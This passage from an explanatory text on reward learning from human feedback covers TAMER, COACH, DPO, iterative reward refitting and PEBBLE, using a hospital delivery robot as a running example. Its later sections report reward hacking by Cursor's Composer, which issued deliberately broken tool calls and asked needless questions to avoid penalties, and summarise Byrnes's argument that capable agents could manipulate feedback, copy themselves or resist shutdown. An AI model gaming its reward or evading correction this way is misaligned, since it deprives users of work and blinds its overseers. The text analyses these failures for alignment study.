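- A press is a judgement of the action, with its consequences already counted. TAMER, the system that Knox and Stone used for Tetris, fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to the presses and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It adds nothing up over time.
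- A press is a judgement of the action compared with what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built an algorithm called COACH on this reading.

If the robot's goal is to maximise the sum of the presses, and a trainer praises each step towards the ward but forgets to punish each step back, the robot gets the most reward by pacing up and down. MacGlashan and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle and report that earlier studies often found it. TAMER avoids this because it never adds up the presses. It only has to work out which action each press refers to, so it spreads the credit over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second, ignoring the most recent 0.2 seconds because people don't react that fast.

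If TAMER interprets feedback correctly, the same action in the same state should get the same feedback however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. They asked online workers to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. After the dog's first step in that round, workers rated it on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Their feedback on this step depended on the dog's earlier behavior, averaging 9.8 if it had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

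COACH models this with the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is therefore the gain from this action over the agent's habit. The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that had been alright and stayed alright had an advantage of about zero, yet it got clearly negative feedback. Perhaps the workers were comparing it partly with its past and partly with the shortest route.

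The choice of reading starts to matter once the agent improves. Suppose the delivery robot also has a route C, which takes 7 minutes with no close passes. The true rewards are then −6 for A, −9 for B and −7 for C. A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would give these scores:

| Robot's habit | Feedback on A | Feedback on B | Feedback on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Always C | +1 | −2 | 0 |
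| Always A | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Route A is best in every row, but scores from different rows can't be compared. Suppose the robot starts on B, tries C and gets +2. Once C becomes its habit, the trainer stops giving feedback. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, so C keeps its +2. When the robot later tries A and gets +1, TAMER ranks C above A, although A is better.

COACH doesn't store scores. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly after each press $f$:

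$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. A press of +1 makes A more probable, whatever C earned before.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot, a TurtleBot. They used TAMER and many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the score for staying still below the score for driving forward.

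With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. However, one of the paper's co-authors did the training and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so ordinary users might see a smaller difference.

COACH's policy is also guaranteed to converge to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that spreads feedback over earlier actions. Real trainers can't see the policy and have to estimate it by watching the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, trainers can only give −1, 0 or 1, so their feedback sets the direction of the update but carries little information about how large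 it should be.

COACH is the better choice when a trainer watches continuously and the agent is changing. It suits an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice poorly, because the agent learns only while the trainer is present. Asking a person to compare two options avoids much of the dispute, since the person sees both and doesn't have to supply a baseline from memory.

### Every answer as a choice

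Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring nearly all of these kinds of feedback under one formula. They treat whatever a person does as picking an option $o$ from a set of options $O$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function applies only to behaviour. Then

$$P(o \mid R, O) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta R(\psi(o))\right)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp\left(\beta R(\psi(o'))\right)}.$$

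The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When it is 0 they choose at random, and when it is large they nearly always choose the best option. Bayes' rule then turns each choice into evidence about $R$.

For a comparison, the set contains the two clips, and $\psi$ leaves them unchanged. For a demonstration, the set contains every run the person could have performed. For a push on a robot's arm, it contains every possible push, and $\psi$ smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to fit the push. Inverse reward design also fits this description. It treats a designer's written reward as evidence, and the set contains every reward the designer might have written.

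The reward inferred from a stop button depends heavily on getting the set and the grounding right. Pressing the button means that the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run, and not pressing it means that the robot carries on. Suppose a nurse stops the robot as it sets out on route B, and a failed delivery loses 8 points. Stopping it is worthwhile only if $-4 - c$ is below $-8$, so $c$ is probably above 4. But if the nurse expected the robot to start again after a few seconds, stopping it lost almost no reward and shows only that the nurse minded the close pass at all. The robot can't observe which outcome the nurse expected.

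Praise and blame also fit the formula. Jeon and colleagues treat praise as referring to what the robot did and blame as referring to what the trainer expected it to do. Pressing "bad" means that the expected behaviour would have been better. That expectation may rise as the robot improves, so the feedback may depend on the robot's current behaviour, as it does in COACH.

If the answers are independent given the reward, a robot can multiply their probabilities and so learn from a demonstration, three comparisons and a stop together. It can also work out which kind of question would be most informative. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They warn that with a wrong model of the person, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

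### From answers to a penalty

With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Set $\beta = 1$ for now, and divide the top and bottom by $\exp R(A)$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}} = \sigma(R(A) - R(B)).$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability that the person prefers A depends only on the gap between the rewards. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

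In the hospital, the true gap between routes A and B is 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, so 95% of people should choose A.

The hospital has to work backwards from the choices to the gap. Suppose it asks 100 people and 80 choose A. If the gap is $d$, the probability of those answers, called the likelihood, is proportional to

$$\sigma(d)^{80}\,(1 - \sigma(d))^{20}.$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $80 - 100\,\sigma(d) = 0$, so $\sigma(d) = 0.8$ and

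$$d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

With minutes weighted at −1 and a penalty of $c$ points per close pass, the gap is $-6 - (-4 - c) = c - 2$. The fitted value of $c$ is therefore about 3.39, so one close pass lowers the reward as much as roughly three and a half minutes of delay.

A neural network learns from many different pairs in the same way. Call the preferred clip in each pair $w$ and the other $l$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood,

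$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\hat R(w) - \hat R(l)\right),$$

where the sum can also give recent comparisons more weight. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a force of $\sigma(\hat R(l) - \hat R(w))$, which is close to 1 when the model has the order badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right.

In the example, the average loss per answer is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.50 at a gap of 1.39, and rises to 0.65 at a gap of 3. If all 100 people had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no gap would be best. Practical systems therefore add a penalty on large network weights or something similar.

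### What comparisons leave undetermined

The fitted penalty is 3.39, but the true one is 5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 100 independent answers the 95% range for $c$ runs from about 2.9 to 3.9. The fit used $\beta = 1$, but if the true gap is 3 and people answer less reliably, with $\beta$ about 0.46, then 80% will also choose A. This one question therefore isn't enough to tell a small penalty from careless answers.

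A second question, asking people to choose between two routes without close passes, one of which is a minute shorter, can be used to estimate $\beta$. About 73% should choose the shorter route if $\beta$ is 1, but only about 61% if $\beta$ is 0.46. A hospital that wants $c$ in minutes therefore needs to include some pairs that differ only in time. Even then, the model attributes the minority's choices to random error, when those people may want something different.

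Comparisons also can't fix the zero point of the reward, because adding the same number to both options leaves every choice unchanged. This is often harmless, but suppose the clips are all 30 seconds long and the model has learned a reward per minute. Adding 2 points per minute changes no prediction about those clips, but it turns a penalty of 1 point per minute into a bonus of 1. A robot rewarded over whole deliveries would then start taking longer than necessary. The designer has to fix the zero point another way, for example by comparing complete deliveries of different lengths.

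*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit comparisons or demonstrations equally well, even with infinite data. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used, since some differences between these functions don't affect which policy is best.

Lambert raises a more basic objection. A reward model compresses several things people care about into one number, and it treats answers as independent even though a person's preferences may shift during a long labelling session. How the options appear on the screen can also affect the person's choice. One number may be good enough for the robot, because the hospital has to pick a route anyway.

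### How the 2017 system worked

Christiano and colleagues put these pieces together in a form that later work largely followed. Their system ran three processes at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person picks one, calls them equally good or says that they can't compare them. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person can't compare.
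3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and its new scores go back to the agent.

The reward model was usually an average of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. To choose its questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

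They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes get even an obvious choice wrong. This changes the predicted share choosing A to $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$. In the hospital example, the fitted gap rises from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 5$, and the penalty rises from 3.39 to 3.61.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, keeping the real score hidden from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. For the robot tasks, the researchers removed the usual penalty for large motor forces, because a person watching a clip can't see them. Any reward learned from the feedback of people watching an agent has the same limitation.

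With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, they did slightly better than robots trained on the real reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. This speeds up learning, but it mixes reward with value, which can cause problems if the environment changes.

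The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. The agents improved substantially on most games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the real score. Overtaking a car by random trial and error is difficult, and people rewarded any progress towards it.

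The human results come from a single run per task, and one author gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little. The costs are more persuasive. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, comparable to the roughly \$25 for computing.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model when training language models. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal of raising the reward without letting the policy move too far from its starting point:

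$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) This problem has an exact solution,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

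where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the starting policy:

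$$-\sum \log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting policy. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting.

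Suppose the robot starts by choosing routes A and B equally often, and 80% of people prefer A. With $\lambda = 1$, DPO trains it to take A 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the odds become 16 to 1, so it takes A about 94% of the time. Fitting the reward gap of 1.39 first and then optimising it under the same KL penalty gives the same policies.

In practice the two methods differ because neither reaches its optimum exactly. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this job, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. Both models did much worse on news articles, which they had not trained on, but DPO still led, beating the human-written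 summaries 36% of the time against 26% for PPO.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO is a good default for a fixed set of comparisons between answers to the same prompts. It suits the delivery robot less well because clips of a moving robot usually start from different situations, so the terms that cancel for a shared prompt no longer cancel.

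DPO's policy contains an implicit reward, given by the logarithms in its loss, but a separate reward model is easier to test on its own. The reward model can also score behaviour that nobody has labelled, so the agent can keep practising between questions. When the robot finds a route that no judge has seen, those scores become guesses, and the hospital has to decide which clips to show people next.

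## Retraining the reward while the agent learns

Suppose the delivery robot finds a shortcut through the waiting room that takes 2 minutes and involves one close pass. No judge has seen a clip of it. The hospital's reward subtracts 1 point per minute and 3.39 points per close pass, a penalty fitted to 100 people's choices between routes A and B. The shortcut therefore scores −5.39, better than route A's −6, and training teaches the robot to take it. But some patients in the waiting room are on crutches, and a close pass there lowers the true reward by 8 points, compared with 5 in the corridor, so the shortcut's true reward is −10.

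The building hasn't changed, and neither have people's wishes. The reward failed because the hospital stopped asking questions before the robot had finished learning.

### The loop

To avoid this, the hospital can keep asking while the robot trains:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Choose which clips to show people.
3. Collect their answers and add them to the old ones.
4. Refit the reward model to the whole collection.
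5. Train the policy on the new reward for a while.
6. Check the new policy against something other than the reward model, such as complaints or fresh human judgements, and go back to the previous version if it is worse.
7. Start again from step 1.

The old answers matter in step 4 because the robot's new clips contain no close passes once it has gone back to route A. A reward model fitted only to those clips could lose the penalty that keeps the robot out of the waiting room.

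*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the loop for language models. In round $t$, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the comparison joins the dataset $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$. The next reward model is

$$r^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_r \left\{ \ell(r, \mathcal{D}^{(t)}) - \alpha J^\star(r) \right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $J^\star(r)$ is roughly the best score that any policy could reach under $r$. Subtracting $\alpha J^\star(r)$ makes the fit optimistic. If the answers so far leave open whether an untried route is good, the fitted reward leans towards "good", the robot tries the route, and the next comparison helps to settle the question. This is reasonable for a chatbot in training, where a bad answer costs little. A hospital robot should do this kind of exploring in simulation, because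 the cautious planning described earlier is safer around patients.

How often to collect comparisons and retrain depends partly on the computing required. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The offline schedule collects every comparison from the starting policy and fits the reward once. The periodic schedule stops after every 25,600 comparisons and retrains both the policy and the reward model from their starting points. The online schedule adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. An online version that also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose its questions needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. A larger reward model stood in for people and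 made all the comparisons, so the tenfold reduction has been shown only for simulated judges with fixed tastes.

Earlier online methods had a habit of improving for a while and then collapsing. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. If the reward model gives a response $Y$ a probability $p$ of beating another response $Y'$, the signal for $Y$ is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

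Without the small positive number $\epsilon$, a response with $p = 0.8$ gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Adding $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, changes these rewards to +0.35 and −0.25, so training encourages the first response slightly more than it discourages the second. Saving old versions or slowing the learning also avoided the collapse, but produced worse final policies.

### Why a reward fitted once goes stale

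Ackermann and colleagues trace the problem to the combination of two conditions. The first is covariate shift, in which some cases become more common and others rarer while the right answer for each case stays the same. The second is misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters gives the right answer for every case. The hospital's reward is misspecified because it has one penalty for all close passes, but the corridor and the waiting room need different penalties.

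In symbols, let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best predict people's choices about the starting policy's behaviour, and $\theta^*$ the ones that best predict their choices about the current policy $\pi^i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the expected loss on the current policy's behaviour. More answers about the starting policy don't help, as noted earlier, because they only bring the fit closer to $\theta^\circ$.

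*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which a frozen reward failed this way. The reward scored responses on eight features, including length, to distinguish the model's responses from human demonstrations. Length separated the two groups at the start. When researchers froze the reward, the policy learned to raise its score by changing the length of its responses. Refitting the reward on recent responses suppressed this, although how much the responses improved depended on which features the reward could use.

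However, the reward doesn't always go stale over a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge model's scores with an answer key while a small language model trained on those scores. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, even though the judge had not been calibrated on any of those answers. This comparison is a good way to carry out step 6 of the loop, but it requires an answer key.

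### Refitting without new answers

The direct remedy is to show people clips of the new behaviour. Because that costs time and money, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old answers and give more weight to those about behaviour that has become common. The weight for a comparison between a winner $a_w$ and a loser $a_l$ in situation $s$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)},$$

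where $\pi^1$ is the starting policy. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss that fresh comparisons from the current policy would have given.

Suppose the robot originally took route A on 60% of trips, route B on 30% and the shortcut on 10%, so the data includes a few clips of the shortcut. It now takes them on 20%, 20% and 60% of trips. A comparison between route A and the shortcut gets a weight of $(0.2 \times 0.6)/(0.6 \times 0.1) = 2$. A comparison between routes A and B gets $(0.2 \times 0.2)/(0.6 \times 0.3)$, or about 0.22. The refitted penalty therefore moves towards the 8 points that patients would want. If the robot had never taken the shortcut at the start, there would be no comparisons involving it to reweight. A language model gives every response some probability, so the formula is always defined, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance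 still won't turn up in the data.

Large weights also make the fit unstable because a few careless answers can dominate it. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks a weight of a million to about 1.01. They refitted the reward after every 100,000 training samples, each time resetting the learned value function and making the latest policy, instead of the starting one, the reference for the KL penalty.

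On a task of summarising forum posts, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model acted as the judge. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the feedback and did the judging, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. A separate single-run comparison on the summarising task shows where the gain came from:

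| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Value function reset | 60.0% |
| KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement, and the version that tested this kept the original reward model throughout. The weights are so close to equal that some of the remaining improvement could come from the refit itself rather than the weights, and the comparison has no refit with equal weights to rule this out. The full procedure works, and the argument about covariate shift is sound, but the results are weak evidence that the reweighting contributes much.

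Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model a new source of information instead. Their method, R2M, uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes internally while processing a response. They found that two responses with similar hidden states tend to get similar human judgements and similar rewards. R2M feeds these states into the reward model through a small added component and relies on them more as training goes on. After each policy update, it retrains only that component and the final scoring layer, which takes little enough computation to do at every step.

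On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 judges chatbot answers, R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.2% to 38.2%. On summaries of forum posts, another model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, depending on the policy it had trained with. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit, so the states seem to carry useful information.

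But R2M collects no new human answers. For each prompt, it labels the response that currently scores highest as the winner and the one that scores lowest as the loser. If the hospital's reward model gave the waiting-room shortcut the highest score, this procedure would train it to score the shortcut even higher. Self-labelling can hurt performance. When Huang and colleagues retrained the scoring layer on such labels without the hidden states, the summarising model's win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

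In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the bolder assumption that the updated policy's answers are better than the old policy's. They discard a pair of answers if the current reward model strongly disagrees, and they stop when that model's scores for the policy no longer improve. Both checks rely on the reward model that may be at fault, so an exploit it scores highly would pass them. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model on the policy's own responses, after filtering out ambiguous ones. These methods are useful when human feedback is limited, but someone still has to look at the new behaviour from time to time.

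### Learning from a reward that keeps moving

Refitting the reward makes learning harder for the agent, because the reward it learns from keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy from its latest behaviour and then discard that experience, so experience scored under an old reward is soon gone. The drawback is that the agent needs a lot of new experience.

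Off-policy methods need less practice because they store experience and learn from it many times. Each stored step contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and training moves the estimated return $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma V(s').$$

If the robot stored a trip through the waiting room with a reward of −5.39, it will keep learning from that number after the hospital has raised the penalty to 8.

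*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring all stored experience after every refit. The trip now has a reward of −10, and the robot can learn from it without repeating it or asking anyone another question. Before the first question, PEBBLE also gets the agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, because a person can learn little from comparing two clips of random movement.

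On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method, even with 2,100 comparisons, performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues tested relabelling separately on a four-legged walking task and found a large improvement over ten runs, which they report as a learning curve without a summary figure. In these tests, a program answered every comparison according to the true reward. In a smaller trial with the authors as judges, a simulated walker learned to use both legs from 200 comparisons. An agent trained on the benchmark's written reward had reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

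Relabelling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the agent's value estimates adjust more slowly. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they refitted the reward every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000, and they suspect the value function was still inaccurate after each reset. Asghari and colleagues' policy update doesn't use a learned value function, which may be why they could adjust the reward after every 64 comparisons.

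### Choosing the next question

People can judge only a small share of what an agent does, so the choice of clips matters. By default, PEBBLE asked people about pairs of clips for which the reward model's prediction was least certain. On the four-legged task, this method worked better than choosing pairs at random, as did choosing pairs for which several reward models gave different predictions. On the simpler tasks, neither method helped.

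The two methods differ when people are divided. Suppose three reward models all give route A a 50% chance of being preferred to route C, because half the staff prefer each one. When the shortcut is compared with route A, the three models give it chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Both pairs average 50%, so a rule based on the average can't separate them. A rule based on disagreement selects the pair with the shortcut, because the models would learn more from another answer about it.

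Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both where to ask and what kind of answer to request. Their robot already has a reward for its task and needs to learn a penalty for side effects, such as breaking a vase. It groups similar situations together and takes at least one from each group. In later rounds, it asks more questions in groups where the last answers most contradicted its predictions. To choose between formats such as approval, correction and ranking, it considers:

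- how likely the person is to answer in that format
- how much effort the answer takes
- how closely its predictions matched the feedback after earlier uses of the format
- how rarely it has tried the format.

For the hospital, this would mean more questions about the waiting room and fewer about empty corridors.

In four simulated tasks, this method led to side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those from the other ways of asking for feedback that were tested. On a city navigation task, the robot's average travel cost rose from about 36 to 49 as it learned to avoid damaging grass. A robot that knew the true penalties had a cost of 51, so most of the extra travel was justified. The method assumes that every answer is immediate and correct. Most of the feedback in the tests was simulated, and busy nurses would give less reliable answers.

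### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran the whole loop with paying customers to train its coding agent, Composer. Cursor had found it easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, so it took the training signal from real use.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes) from users' work with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the version in training or one very close to it. This keeps policy shift small,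 but the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. The post doesn't give the starting rates, number of users or margin of error, or specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The gains are modest, but they could add up if the company can make such improvements several times a day.

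Composer also learned two exploits. It works by issuing tool calls, which are commands such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted edit and −1 for a rejected one, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt gets an average reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, while a broken call gets 0 because the example is discarded. Training makes failed attempts rarer but never discourages broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples, which would give each a reward of −1 in this example. The post doesn't explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

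In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code, and nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more often. This exploit was harder to fix than the first because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so penalising every question would have been a mistake. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, saw it falling steeply, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. The post doesn't give the new formula.

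Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. In their view, each exploit works as a bug report. This argument is fair for the exploits they describe, which left users without the code they had asked for, but less convincing for mistakes that users can't see. An edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months, and the reward will count it as a success. Live feedback can also give an agent a reason to influence its users' reactions. Simulated tasks don't avoid exploits either. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports unexpected reward hacking on synthetic tasks that the company scored with automated tests.

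### A reward that users keep adjusting

Cursor's engineers repaired the reward by hand. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose making such adjustments part of the learning process. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as costs, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would combine these signals to suit a user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The combination would then keep changing in response to how satisfied the user is.

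Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation. In a simple version, the signals are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the network gives them weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy $\pi_w$ that maximises the expected total of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights whose policy gets the best user feedback $F$:

$$\max_w F(\pi_w).$$

A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. The delivery robot's signals would be minutes and close passes, and staff feedback would adjust the 3.39.

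Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of very capable agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this would fail for such agents. In his examples, an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If every weighting of such signals rewards something dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate people into giving more positive feedback.

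Byrnes's second argument is that the reward can come too late to correct an agent. An agent that plans ahead usually judges a plan by its learned value function, and the reward arrives only after the agent has carried out the plan. A late correction is good enough for most plans, but not if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward function. Today, developers can run an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, because such an agent could behave well until nobody can correct it.

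Silver gives a partial reply in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He says that if a system began to distress people, their feedback would change its reward before it went too far. He also says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much research remains. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton also think agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical trials would limit how fast the agents could act.

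A stronger reply is that Byrnes's first argument depends on every weighting being dangerous, which isn't true of an agent with limited options. If the robot can only choose between routes A and B, any penalty above 2 gives the right behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results also support regular adjustment when the agent moves only a little between reviews. Cursor's two exploits fit this pattern, since the damage was limited and the engineers could change the reward before the damage grew.

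None of this answers the argument about timing. A later change to the reward of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face couldn't undo the break-in, even though the agents weren't trying to escape correction, as far as anyone has reported. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argues that patching can solve most problems in the range of situations people have already seen and still fail in extreme ones.

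Byrnes limits his claim to future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. In the comments, he predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3, because people can easily give feedback on flagrant lying and cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests fits that prediction, though the rates for some other models don't. The disagreement with Silver and Sutton is therefore mostly about agents that can hide their actions or prevent people from changing their reward. Their proposal has no defence against such agents yet. It is a sensible way to set the penalty for a delivery robot with a working stop button and staff who report problems, provided the staff's answers are reliable enough to learn from.

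## Handling inconsistent and mistaken feedback

The hospital's penalty of 3.39 points per close pass comes from the answers of 100 people, 80 of whom chose route A. The fit treated the other 20 answers as random error, and some of them may have been. But the same 80–20 split could also arise if a fifth of the staff prefer route B, if people at the end of a night shift stopped caring about close passes, or if the camera missed the close pass.

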